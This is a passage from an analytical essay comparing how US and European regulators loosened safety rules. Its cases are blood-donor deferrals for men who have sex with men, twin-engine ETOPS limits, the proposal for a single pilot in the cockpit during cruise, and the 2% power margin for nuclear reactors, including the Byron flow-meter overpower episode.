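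By then the FDA could check the result with the Transfusion-Transmissible Infections Monitoring System (TTIMS), which it had launched in 2014 and which pools test results from about 60% of the American blood supply. Grebe, Busch and colleagues (2020) used it to compare first-time donors in the 15 months before the change with those in the two years after. They separated recent infections from old ones with laboratory tests, because only recent infections indicate how many donors might be in the window period. The estimated risk of HIV went from 0.32 to 0.35 per million transfusions of red cells from first-time donors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

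The study could not exclude a real increase. Among male first-time donors, the 95% confidence interval for the change in new infections ran from a fall of 1.74 to a rise of 3.58 per 100,000 person-years. The upper figure is higher than the rate Saifee and colleagues report for all first-time donors. But even that rise, multiplied by a ten-day window, would add only about one undetected infection per million donations from these men. The FDA could tolerate considerable uncertainty about donors' behaviour because the window was so short.

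Steele, Dodd and colleagues (2020) found slight but statistically significant rises in the share of first-time donors with HIV between the first and fourth years of monitoring. The rises occurred among women as well as men, which suggests that the new rule for men was not the main cause.

In April 2020 the FDA shortened the wait to three months. It relied on the TTIMS results, the absence of reported safety problems in Britain and Canada after they made the same change, and the ability of nucleic acid tests to detect HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C within three months of infection. The COVID-19 pandemic had caused blood shortages, so the FDA let blood centres apply the rule immediately. It also set a three-month wait for people who had sold sex or injected drugs, who had previously been excluded indefinitely.

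### Why wait three months for a ten-day window

A donor who caught HIV at his last sexual contact should test positive about ten days later, and the three-month wait is nine times as long. Part of the margin is for hepatitis B and C, because the same questions are used to screen for all three viruses and the wait has to be long enough for the slowest to become detectable. The rest provides some protection if a donor misremembers a date or an infection takes unusually long to become detectable. Carter BloodCare calls the three-month wait "highly conservative".

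The nine months that the FDA removed from the waiting period in 2020 had added much less protection than the three that remained. Tests normally detect an infection more than three months old, so the laboratory would have discarded most of the infected blood that the longer wait kept out. The longer wait could still prevent harm when staff would have mistakenly released a unit that tested positive, which is why the working group studied such mistakes.

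A waiting period does not help if a donor conceals recent sex. Blood centres have found people who donated while taking drugs for an HIV infection they knew they had.

### The same questions for every donor

A three-month wait still excluded a man who had been with the same uninfected male partner for twenty years, while a heterosexual donor with several new partners could give blood. Britain changed this in 2021 and Canada in 2022. The FDA cites a 2020 review in which Britain's FAIR (For the Assessment of Individualised Risk) group examined whether donor selection could be based on individual risk instead of population risk. British and Canadian researchers found that the most important sexual risk factors were new or multiple partners and, among people with such partners, anal sex.

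The FDA also funded its own study, ADVANCE. Researchers surveyed sexually active gay and bisexual men aged 18 to 39 in eight American cities who were interested in donating, and tested them for HIV and for drugs that prevent it. *HIV Risk Behavior Profiles* (Custer et al., 2023) estimated that about a quarter might be eligible under individual questions. Such a survey can estimate how many men a new rule would admit and what risks they report, but it is far too small to measure an infection rate of a few per 100,000. The FDA therefore had to rely on other countries' experience and the performance of the tests to judge that the blood supply would stay safe.

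In May 2023 the FDA recommended asking every donor, regardless of sex, about new or multiple partners in the past three months. Anyone who reports either is asked about anal sex in the same period, and must wait three months if the answer is yes. Like the antibody test for natalizumab, the questions sort people by risk, but they depend on honest answers. Iceland introduced gender-neutral rules on 1 September 2026, as Lavers (2026) reports in *Iceland implements gender-neutral blood donor rules*.

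The new questions exclude few of the people who come to donate. The blood collector Vitalant compared the year before the change with the year after, and AABB, the main American association for blood banking, described the results in a report from its annual meeting, *No Increase in Transfusion-Transmitted HIV or Hepatitis B Following Implementation of IDA* (2024). About 2% of both men and women reported new or multiple partners, but the follow-up question excluded only 0.10% of men and 0.08% of women. These figures don't count anyone who stayed at home because they expected to be refused, so they may understate how many people the rule keeps away.

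### Where the test is still blind

The FDA kept an exclusion for people who take drugs to prevent HIV. These drugs greatly reduce the chance of infection, but if a person becomes infected anyway, the drugs can weaken the antibody response and keep the virus at a level too low for a nucleic acid test to detect. The window in which tests can miss an infection may then be much longer than ten days. Donors must therefore wait three months after their last pill or two years after their last injection, because injected drugs stay in the body longer. In July 2025 AABB added lenacapavir, an injected drug that protects for up to six months per dose, to the drugs that require a two-year wait.

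People who have ever taken drugs to treat HIV are permanently barred from donating blood. Treatment can reduce the virus to an undetectable level, which prevents transmission through sex. But a transfusion puts a large volume of blood directly into a vein, and the remaining virus may be enough to infect the recipient.

Newer research on American donors whose HIV tests were repeatedly positive found that the antibody tests used in large laboratories worked reliably even when donors were taking HIV drugs, according to CTS (2026), a company that tests donated blood. The researchers thought this was probably because the donors had started the drugs after developing antibodies. Someone who catches HIV while already taking a preventive drug may never develop a normal antibody response, so the finding is weak evidence for relaxing the part of the rule that covers preventive drugs.

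A man who takes a drug to prevent HIV may well be less likely to have the virus than a man with the same sex life who doesn't. The FDA excludes him because the drug can make a negative test unreliable. The exclusion should end when a test can detect infections despite the drugs, however many people take them. Until then, the exclusion gives donors a reason to stop taking a drug that protects them, and the FDA tells blood centres to warn them not to.

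### Too slow or too fast

Critics called the old ban discriminatory, as AJMC (2025) notes, and the timetable gives them a strong case. American blood centres had nucleic acid tests for about sixteen years before the FDA lifted the indefinite exclusion, and the wait that replaced it was still more than thirty times as long as the tests' window period. The FDA could reply that it had no good way to detect harm from a new rule until TTIMS existed, but it had been discussing the ban since 1997 and could have built such a system earlier.

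The opposite criticism starts from the 1980s, when officials and blood centres acted too late to protect people with haemophilia and other recipients. Someone who needs blood in an emergency cannot choose the donor. The FDA also adopted the three-month rule during a shortage and replaced it in 2023, two years before the main analyses of how the rule had performed came out. Brazil changed its policy by law without a prior risk assessment, according to AABB's *Brazilian Data Confirm IDA Not Associated With Increased HIV Risk* (2025).

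The results were reassuring in both countries. In the United States, Saifee and colleagues report that the estimated risk from HIV in the window period fell from 0.45 per million donations under the 12-month rule to 0.23 under the three-month rule. The shorter wait is unlikely to have caused the fall, but any harm it did was too small to reverse the trend. In Brazil, researchers examined about 1.68 million donations and found 853 donors with HIV, 95 of them recently infected. They saw no evidence of a higher risk to recipients.

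*Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations*, a systematic review of modelling studies, found that every plausible scenario for relaxing the rules increased the risk, by between 0.001 and 0.120 infected units per million donations. For the 17 million donations a year in the World Health Organization's European region, that means at most about two more infected units a year. Because the increase is so small, the critics who wanted faster change have the stronger argument, though the people who would receive those units gain nothing from a fairer rule.

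### Infections since 2023

The largest comparison so far covers 18.15 million donations to four American blood collectors, divided almost equally between the 15 months before they adopted individual questions and the 15 months after. AABB's *No Change in HIV Prevalence in Blood Collections Following Implementation of IDA* (2025) reports that the share of donations with HIV or hepatitis B remained stable and the share with hepatitis C fell slightly. Syphilis rose from 35 to 45 per 100,000 donations, in line with its rise in the general population. HIV increased slightly among donors aged 25 to 54 and among Hispanic donors, and the researchers called for continued monitoring.

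Such a study would have roughly an even chance of missing a true rise of a fifth, because the rise could pass for random variation. Before the change, America's Blood Centers reported 439 HIV-positive donations among 21.96 million, or 20 per million. At that rate, each 15-month period would contain about 180. Donations in the window period are far rarer. At 0.23 per million, nine million donations would include about two, which no laboratory could identify. The FDA therefore has to infer the danger to recipients from the infections that tests do detect.

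Another worry was that people who feared a recent infection would donate to get a free test, when the test was most likely to miss it. TTIMS researchers found no sign of this. After the rules loosened, first-time donors with HIV had been infected for longer, on average, than those who donated before the change, according to AABB's *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025). But the average would also rise if more people with old infections donated, even if the number with recent infections stayed the same.

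In summer 2026, TTIMS researchers reported that new infections among repeat donors had remained stable under individual questions. But they were concerned about rising rates of new HIV and hepatitis B infections among first-time donors and among donors overall, according to CTS. The estimates depend on a small number of donations that tested positive for viral genetic material, so a few more or fewer cases could change them. In its 2023 guidance, the FDA promised continued monitoring but did not say how large or lasting a rise would lead it to tighten the rules again.

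## Long ocean flights on two engines, and airliners with one pilot

When aviation regulators let twin-engine airliners fly far from any airport, they set a numerical limit on how often engines may shut down in flight, unlike the FDA with its donor rules. Years later, European regulators considered letting one pilot fly an airliner while the other slept, but they kept the two-pilot rule, largely because nobody could monitor a pilot as reliably as an engine.

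### Why twins had to stay within an hour of an airport

An airliner that loses one of its two engines can fly on with the other, but the longer it takes to reach a runway, the more likely the second engine is to fail on the way. American regulators limited this risk as early as 1936, when airlines had to show usable airfields every 100 miles along a route. In 1953 they replaced the distance with a time limit, which required aircraft with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, measured in still air at the speed the aircraft can hold with one engine out. The rule applied over land as well as water.

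In 1964 the regulators exempted three-engine aircraft with turbine engines from the limit. They kept it for two-engine aircraft because engines were not yet reliable enough, according to *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Jet engines later proved far more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for, but for years the FAA had little reason to reconsider it, because most twin-engine jets could not carry a useful load across an ocean. By the mid-1980s some could, and airlines stood to gain from a change. The FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) then set out how an airline could get permission to fly beyond the one-hour limit.

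The FAA required twin-engine jets on long ocean routes to have a level of safety "consistent with" that of the three- and four-engine jets already flying them. Under this equal-safety threshold, the new activity must be no more dangerous than the one it would replace, whatever its benefits. The FAA also required cargo fire suppression to last long enough for the aircraft to reach a runway, which meant the longest diversion plus 15 minutes of holding, an approach and a landing.

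### The steps beyond sixty minutes

Long ocean flights on two engines are usually called ETOPS, which first stood for extended twin-engine operations. The FAA allowed diversions of up to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. In 2000 it allowed up to 207 minutes in the North Pacific. It proposed a general rule in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) and adopted it in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). Twin-engine planes can now go beyond 180 minutes, mostly in specified remote regions.

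An airline needs two approvals, one for the design of the aircraft with its particular engines and one for its own maintenance and flying. For the design, the airworthiness rules in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* set a maximum rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over 12 months across every such aircraft in the world:

- 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes
- 0.02 for up to 180 minutes
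- 0.01 beyond 180 minutes

A manufacturer that qualifies for 120 minutes with a rate above 0.02 must also list the corrective actions that would lower that rate to 0.02.

The FAA normally requires the world fleet to have flown at least 250,000 engine-hours before it approves a design on its service record. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that should produce about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate. It is thin evidence for the strictest limit, 0.01 per 1,000, because even with no shutdowns the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.012.

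Airlines also had to gain experience at each stage before they could move to the next. Under the original route to approval, an airline had to fly the aircraft for 12 months before starting 120-minute operations, and then fly those for another 12 months before starting 180-minute operations.

Manufacturers and airlines can now replace much of this experience with tests and proven procedures. Under the European rules, a manufacturer runs an engine through 3,000 simulated flights with its rotors deliberately unbalanced, simulates three long diversions at high power, and takes the engine apart to look for damage. Most later airline approvals in the United States came through an accelerated process that does not require experience with the particular aircraft. Regulators could accept these substitutes because they already had years of service records from similar engines.

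### The chance of losing both engines

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives a formula for the risk of a double failure in its guidance on ETOPS, *Chapter I General Considerations*:

p = [2 × C × (T − t) × M × t] / T

Here p is the probability per flight hour that both engines fail independently, T is the length of the flight in hours, and t is the length of the diversion in hours. C is the shutdown rate in cruise, which EASA puts at half the overall rate. M is the shutdown rate for an engine at the high power it needs after the other has failed, which EASA puts at twice the overall rate. The 2 is there because either engine can fail first.

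For a ten-hour flight with a 180-minute diversion and an overall rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, C is 0.01 per 1,000 hours and M is 0.04. The chance that one engine fails in the first seven hours is 2 × 0.00001 × 7, or about 1 in 7,100. The chance that the other then fails during the diversion is 0.00004 × 3, or about 1 in 8,300. Multiplying the two gives a double failure on about 1 in 60 million flights, or 1.7 per billion flight hours.

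EASA compares this with a target based on past accidents. Modern jets had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes, and the agency allots a hundredth of that, 3 per billion hours, to the independent failure of both engines. For diversions longer than 180 minutes the target is stricter, at 1 per billion. The same calculation for other diversions on a ten-hour flight gives these results:

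| Diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the second engine fails during the diversion | Double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 5,000 | 8.0 |
| 120 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 12,500 | 1.3 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 8,300 | 1.7 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 12,500 | 0.5 |

The formula multiplies by the shutdown rate twice, so halving the rate cuts the risk to a quarter. By this formula, a 120-minute diversion at a rate of 0.05 would miss the European target, which may help explain why the American rule requires a plan to reach 0.02.

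No fleet could have directly demonstrated a rate of 3 double failures per billion hours, because it would have had to fly about a billion hours without one. Regulators could instead calculate the risk of a double failure from single shutdowns, which are common enough to count and rarely hurt anyone. Defense Daily calculated that an airline would see about one shutdown in every 6,200 eight-hour flights at a shutdown rate of 0.01, which the fleet had already reached when some twins had 207-minute approval.

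### When one mistake can stop both engines

The calculation multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the engines fail independently. The formula allows for the extra strain on the surviving engine but not for a common cause, such as contaminated fuel or a mechanic who makes the same error on both engines. EASA concedes that engine-related accidents have come mainly from other events, including common causes, human error and engines that broke apart and damaged the aircraft.

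If even a small share of shutdowns had a cause that affected both engines, the resulting double failures would outweigh everything in the table. At an overall shutdown rate of 0.02, a twin in cruise has about 20 shutdowns per million flight hours. If one in a thousand of those shutdowns had a cause that also stopped the other engine, there would be 20 double failures per billion hours, about twelve times the 1.7 from independent failures. This could happen even when single shutdowns are rare, so regulators also need rules aimed at shared causes.

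The FAA therefore tells airlines to avoid doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit. A mechanic who replaces both oil filters, for example, could install both incorrectly. If the work cannot wait, two qualified people should divide it, or one should directly supervise the other. The airline must then confirm that the repair worked before the aircraft flies beyond the normal limit, if necessary by testing it during the first part of the flight.

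These rules do not cover topping up oil, because the FAA does not count it as maintenance. The FAA only encourages airlines to have different people service the two engines, even though it reports that improper servicing has caused shutdowns and diversions.

### Watching the engines in service

Airlines with ETOPS approval must look for signs of wear before an engine fails. The FAA recommends that they analyse engine data at least every five days. They check whether each engine could still run at high power throughout a long diversion without exceeding its temperature and rotor speed limits. They also track oil consumption, because a sudden rise can reveal a leak or a failing part. Before an ETOPS departure, they check that there is enough oil for the trip. An airline must report every unplanned shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours, even if it happened on a short domestic flight.

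Airlines have their own limits for the average shutdown rate over 12 months: 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, 0.03 up to 180 minutes, and 0.02 beyond that. An airline that exceeds its limit must look for a common cause or a systematic error and report its findings within 30 days.

The FAA will not withdraw an approval only because the rate is high. If the engine's design is at fault, the manufacturer has to correct it, and the airline may keep its routes. If the airline's maintenance or operating practices are at fault, the FAA may shorten the diversion time it allows. Federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile also require manufacturers to issue the service information needed to keep the world fleet within its limit. In Europe, EASA can immediately revoke a design approval after a serious event if the manufacturer obtained it through tests instead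 of service experience.

Investigating first makes sense because small airlines can exceed the limit by chance. Three twin-engine airliners that each fly 4,500 hours a year accumulate 27,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown produces a rate of 0.037 per 1,000 engine-hours. The drawback is that the limit is not a full reversal condition, because exceeding it guarantees an inquiry but the FAA still has to decide whether to restrict the airline.

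By 2007 the FAA thought engines had become so reliable that the number of engines mattered less than other dangers of remote flying. Of the 73 losses of cabin pressure in cruise on one manufacturer's aircraft between 1980 and 2000, 33 happened on aircraft with more than two engines. The FAA therefore extended many of the ETOPS requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. Until then, those requirements had been conditions of an exception that only twin-engine aircraft needed.

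### The proposal to leave one pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers asked EASA to consider an exception called extended minimum-crew operations. One pilot would fly alone during part of the cruise while the other slept, and both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. A second, longer-term proposal was to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

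The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that new systems and training could make up for the missing pilot. The aircraft would fly on autopilot, monitor the pilot for signs of incapacity, and stay stable until the other pilot took over. Airlines might then need fewer pilots on long flights. The manufacturers can also point out that the rules already allow one pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

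EASA commissioned a study of the proposal, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers described how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, from routine radio calls to engine fires, and asked what would change if one were asleep. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran two simulator experiments. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and the grogginess that follows sleep. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined how a pilot alone coped with normal flying and with failures. The resting pilot was away for up to 150 minutes.

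Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The manufacturers had not supplied details of several systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would work. They did not show that the proposal was more dangerous. Like the FAA in 1985, EASA expected the side that wanted the exception to support it with evidence.

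### What a second pilot notices

In an older simulator study of subtle incapacity, the other pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice, ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues used this as the standard for any replacement for a second pilot. They found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacity or impairment. They also found none that matched a colleague, who can see sweating or a change in skin colour, notice an illogical action and ask a question.

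Each alternative has a weakness. Pilots would probably refuse to wear sensors for heart or brain activity. Cameras can track eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may make them unreliable. Software can look for illogical commands, but a pilot in cruise may give no commands for long periods. A button that the pilot must press at intervals could produce false alarms or distract from other work. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

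Pilots' reports suggest that a monitor would have to deal with drowsiness far more often than with collapse. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots in the survey also mentioned fatigue more often than any other impairment. These are pilots' own accounts, and the experiment had few participants, so they aren't enough to estimate how often airline pilots would become drowsy.

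The sleeping pilot is also a slow backup. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The experiment did not find that grogginess affected performance, and crews handled an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest. But the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case. Most participants in the A350 experiment also found it hard to follow a procedure that kept a newly woken pilot out of decisions for a fixed time. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

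A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. We can't tell from one error how often this would happen, but almost all the participants were worried about the missing check. Software could check some predictable tasks, though the researchers knew of no system that could check them all.

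The last gap was toilet breaks, which healthy pilots take about every two hours, sooner than the planned 150 minutes. A pilot who could not wait would leave the aircraft to a colleague who might still be half asleep.

### Equal in every situation, or equal overall

EASA's definition of the proposal called for equal safety overall, with new safeguards making up for the absent pilot. Rutten and colleagues assessed each situation separately and based their conclusion on those in which they could not demonstrate equal safety. Their test is stricter than EASA's. A pilot who has slept during the cruise might land more safely, and under EASA's definition that could offset a small added risk earlier in the flight.

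The manufacturers could reasonably object to the stricter test, but they lacked the figures to pass the looser one. The study could not establish whether the extra rest would leave pilots less tired. It also predicted no economic benefit unless regulators allowed longer shifts, and found no sign that they would. Even a regulator willing to accept some risk for a large benefit would have had little reason to do so here.

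Pilots' unions reject the proposal more broadly. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, wrote a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency. IFALPA argued that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for the loss of one, and it doubted that anyone could ever reduce the new risks to a tolerable level. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and demands at least two pilots at every stage of every flight.

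The unions have jobs to protect and manufacturers have aircraft to sell, but neither interest shows which side is right. The study supports the unions' claim that current equipment cannot replace a second pilot, but not their claim that no equipment ever could. In their demand, the transport workers name no evidence that would change their minds, which suggests that they have reasons for the rule besides the lack of a good monitor.

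### Where the rules stood in 2026

On its project page, EASA says that it needs new cockpit technology and more research before it explores the idea further. Its rulemaking now concentrates on a "smart cockpit" for flights with two pilots, with advanced equipment that would reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness. EASA will consider smaller crews only if the technology proves beneficial in normal two-pilot flying. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was also moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation.

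Accounts differ on why EASA stopped. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) attributes the pause partly to strong union opposition, while EASA itself cites the research. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) notes that the agency had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would have to change, months before the final report confirmed this.

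The FAA, meanwhile, withdrew an exemption that had for about 40 years let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets designed for a crew of two. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft and takes effect on 29 September 2026. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the exemption's conditions, according to *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026). *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), from the German news site aero.de, also mentions fatal accidents. Even well-chosen conditions don't protect anyone if pilots ignore them, so a regulator that lifts a restriction has to monitor compliance as well as accidents.

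### Why engines were easier to trust

An engine shutdown is easy to define and record. EASA counts every one between take-off and landing, whatever the cause, and airlines around the world can pool their figures. A pilot's alertness can't be counted in the same way. Drowsiness comes in degrees, pilots judge their own condition poorly after waking, and an error that a colleague quietly corrects may never be recorded.

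The two proposals also differed in whether the backup was ready to take over. A twin-engine airliner on a long diversion still has its second engine running. Under the one-pilot proposal, the second pilot, who is both the backup and the best available monitor of the pilot flying, would be asleep. The manufacturers therefore needed a device that could detect trouble and a way to keep the aircraft safe until the second pilot was fit to help.

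EASA's plan to test the equipment with both pilots present avoids part of this problem. While the device and a second pilot both monitor the same pilot, researchers can count what each misses and how often the device raises a false alarm. Passengers keep the protection of two pilots during the tests. Pilots get drowsy often enough for the tests to produce useful figures fairly soon.

Sudden collapse is much harder to study this way. Rutten and colleagues put its probability among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, but don't say whether that is per hour or per flight. If it is per hour, researchers would need about 60 million hours of flying to see 60 cases. They would have to rely largely on simulators, where volunteers can pretend to collapse but may not do it as a sick pilot would.

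## Nuclear reactors allowed more power because of a better flow meter

For 26 years, US rules required most nuclear plants to show that their emergency cooling would work even if the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power when an accident began. In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let plants with more accurate instruments reduce that margin and produce more electricity. Four reactors in Illinois were already using one of the new instruments for a more modest purpose, which caused them to run above their licensed power for years.

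### The reason for the 2% margin

A reactor's licence limits how much heat it may produce. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and emergency cooling must remove that heat if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. The higher the power was before the break, the more heat there is to remove. A 1974 regulation, Appendix K, therefore required operators to assume 102% of licensed power when they calculated whether the emergency cooling would be sufficient. In effect, a plant could not use the last 2% of the power that its accident analysis covered.

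The regulation said the 2% margin allowed for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error", which suggests there were others. Before relaxing the rule, the NRC searched the record of the original hearings and found no explanation of why the figure was 2%, as it reported in *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000). A staff statement from 1973 attributed the margin to uncertainty in measuring the core's power, and the NRC concluded that this was the only reason. It asked the public whether other uncertainties mattered. Nobody named one, but the six respondents were four electricity companies, the industry's trade association and a manufacturer of flow meters, and all supported the change.

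### How water flow gives the reactor's power

In most plants, neutron detectors give a continuous indication of power, but engineers have to calibrate them against a heat balance. In simplified form:

reactor power ≈ feedwater flow × heat gained by each kilogram of water

Feedwater is the water the plant pumps in to replace what has boiled into steam. Most of the uncertainty in the calculated power comes from measuring the feedwater flow. If the flow reading is 1% too low, the calculated power is also about 1% too low.

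Plants traditionally measured the flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe in which the water speeds up and its pressure drops. Deposits can foul a venturi and make the flow seem higher than it is. The calculated power is then too high, so operators run the reactor below its limit. The plant generates less electricity than it could, but the error is in the safe direction.

Ultrasonic meters do not foul in this way. One type, made by Caldon, times pulses of sound as they cross the moving water. Another, Crossflow, was made by the Advanced Measurement and Analysis Group (AMAG) and sold by Westinghouse. It sends sound across the pipe at two points. Eddies in the water alter the signal, and a computer works out how long the same pattern takes to travel between the two points.

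### Exchanging the margin for an instrument

The owner of Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas, proposed to use a Caldon meter to reduce the uncertainty to about 1% and raise the plant's power by about 1%, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1998). The NRC granted an exemption, and when other companies wanted the same, it changed the rule. From 31 July 2000, a plant could assume any power between 100% and 102% that its measurement uncertainty justified, but it still needed a licence amendment before raising its power.

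Suppose a better meter cuts the uncertainty from 2% to 0.4%. If P is the old licensed power and N the new one, the accident analysis already covers 1.02 × P, so

N × 1.004 = 1.02 × P, which gives N ≈ 1.016 × P.

The plant can produce about 1.6% more heat within the same analysed limit. For a reactor licensed at 3,586.6 megawatts of heat, that is about 57 megawatts.

The NRC argued that the 2% mattered little compared with the other cautious assumptions in Appendix K, such as adding 20% to the heat that the fuel gives off after shutdown. Experiments since 1974 suggested that the required calculations overstated the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit, whereas a 1% change in power changed that temperature by only about 15°F. The trade association claimed that plants would be safer because they would be less likely to exceed the analysed power. The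 NRC disagreed, because a plant that uses the better measurement to raise its power may end up with a slightly smaller safety margin overall. It also decided to gain experience with applications before setting detailed criteria for accepting them.

### Warnings at Byron

Exelon's Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois each have two reactors, all of nominally the same design. Exelon used Crossflow there to recover power lost to fouling. Engineers periodically divided the ultrasonic flow reading by the venturi's and used the ratio to correct the venturi's reading. This use required neither a new licence nor an NRC review, and the 2% margin stayed in place.

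Tests in spring 1999 indicated that each Byron reactor could gain 12 more megawatts of electricity than each Braidwood reactor, a difference nobody could explain. Braidwood raised its power in June, but Byron waited. *An AMAG Analogy* (2004), a case study that Exelon later used in training, lists the warnings that followed. A consultant called an increase "imprudent" without better data, and Byron's own thermal performance engineer opposed it. At a meeting in January 2000, participants voted to go ahead over the objections of four technical staff, mainly because nobody had identified a fault in the technology. The presentation to senior executives omitted those objections, and Byron began using the meter in May.

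The engineers who doubted Byron's new meter had to show that it was wrong, whereas EASA had expected aircraft manufacturers to show that a lone pilot would be safe. In June 2000 a Braidwood engineer pointed out that several other indicators put Byron's power about 1.36% above Braidwood's, while the ultrasonic meters showed the plants as almost equal. Either the meters were wrong, or all those indicators were wrong in the same direction and by about enough to explain the difference, which the engineer thought doubtful.

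In February 2002 two engineers from another part of Exelon reached a similar conclusion, and Byron stopped using the correction. Five days later the company's fuel specialists reported that their data could neither confirm nor refute the meter's accuracy. Exelon treated this as sufficient reason for Byron to resume using the correction.

### Why the display stayed at 100%

Operators adjust a reactor until its calculated power reaches the target. If the flow reading is 2% too low, they raise the power until the display shows 100%, and true power is then about 102%. The display shows 100% however large the error is. After 2001 the average correction factor at Byron 1 was 0.976, so if the venturis had been right, true power was 100/0.976, or about 102.5%, when the display showed 100%.

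Testing the meter's parts did not reveal the problem either. *Byron Station, Unit 1, Licensed Thermal Power Limit Verification* (Jury, 2003), Exelon's formal reply to the NRC's questions, describes how engineers swapped computers, electronics and software versions and got the same correction each time. These consistent results did not show that the correction was accurate.

Byron had kept its 2% margin, so a 1% error would have left it within the power that the margin covered. If a plant had exchanged its margin for 1.6% more power, the same error would take it to about 102.6% of its old licensed power, above the 102% in its accident analysis. An error of 2.62%, Byron's largest, would take it to 104.3%.

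In *Communication Plan for Bulletin 2004-xx*, an NRC document from June 2004, Dyer knew of no plant with such a power increase that had exceeded its licence. This is only mildly reassuring, since Exelon took more than three years to confirm the problem at Byron. Dyer also explained that the NRC had found it hard to be certain because the ultrasonic meters were supposed to be more accurate than conventional ones, so a disagreement between the two did not show which was wrong.

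### The checks that exposed the error

*Bases for Concern Regarding Byron Thermal Power Operating Point* (Rebstock, 2003) presents an NRC engineer's case against the meter. Many readings at Byron differed from what engineers expected. Each difference might have been within the normal range, but all pointed towards higher power, which would be unlikely if the differences were random.

Electricity output was the simplest check. In standardised tests, Byron 1 produced 12.9 megawatts more than Braidwood 1 before an unrelated upgrade raised both plants' power, and 16 megawatts more afterwards. The gap was a little over 1% of Byron 1's output. Before the upgrade, the ultrasonic correction was 1.8% at Byron 1 and 0.4% at Braidwood 1, a difference of 1.4 percentage points, which is roughly the same as the gap in output.

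Another clue was that in May 2001 Byron 1's turbine steam valves were already wide open at an indicated 98.3% of the new licensed power. Without the ultrasonic correction, the calculated power would have been about 100.6%.

Fuel use was harder to interpret. Engineers compare how long the fuel sustains full power with how long they expected it to, and they measure the gap by the boron in the cooling water. At Byron 1 this gap grew from 15 parts per million before the meter to 50 in the first full fuel cycle with it. Jury equated 10 parts per million with about three days of full power, so the increase of 35 represents ten or eleven days in a cycle of roughly 18 months, or about 2%. Exelon replied that the gap was within the range of 10 to 60 seen at its other three reactors, but the 60 came from Byron 2, whose power was also too high.

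Exelon's own figures also pointed to a problem. The stated uncertainty was 1.07% for the venturi's flow reading and 0.69% for the ultrasonic one. If the two errors are independent, the readings should normally differ by no more than √(1.07² + 0.69²), or about 1.3%, yet they differed by 2.4%. Fouling could explain the gap, but it tends to build up over time, and Exelon had seen no change since 1999 that it could attribute to fouling. Jury nonetheless concluded that Byron 1 was within its limit, largely because technicians had installed the meter according to approved guidance.

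In August 2003 Exelon compared the four ultrasonic meters on Byron 1's branch pipes with another on the main pipe that feeds them. The readings differed by 1.572%, more than the statistical limit of 0.70%. Exelon reduced power at both Byron reactors and told the NRC. It blamed the difference on noise that pressure pulses in the branch pipes had added to the signal. In *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003), the company estimated that Byron 1 had exceeded its power limit by at most 1.6% and Byron 2 by at most 0.4%. Both estimates assumed that the meter on the main pipe was right.

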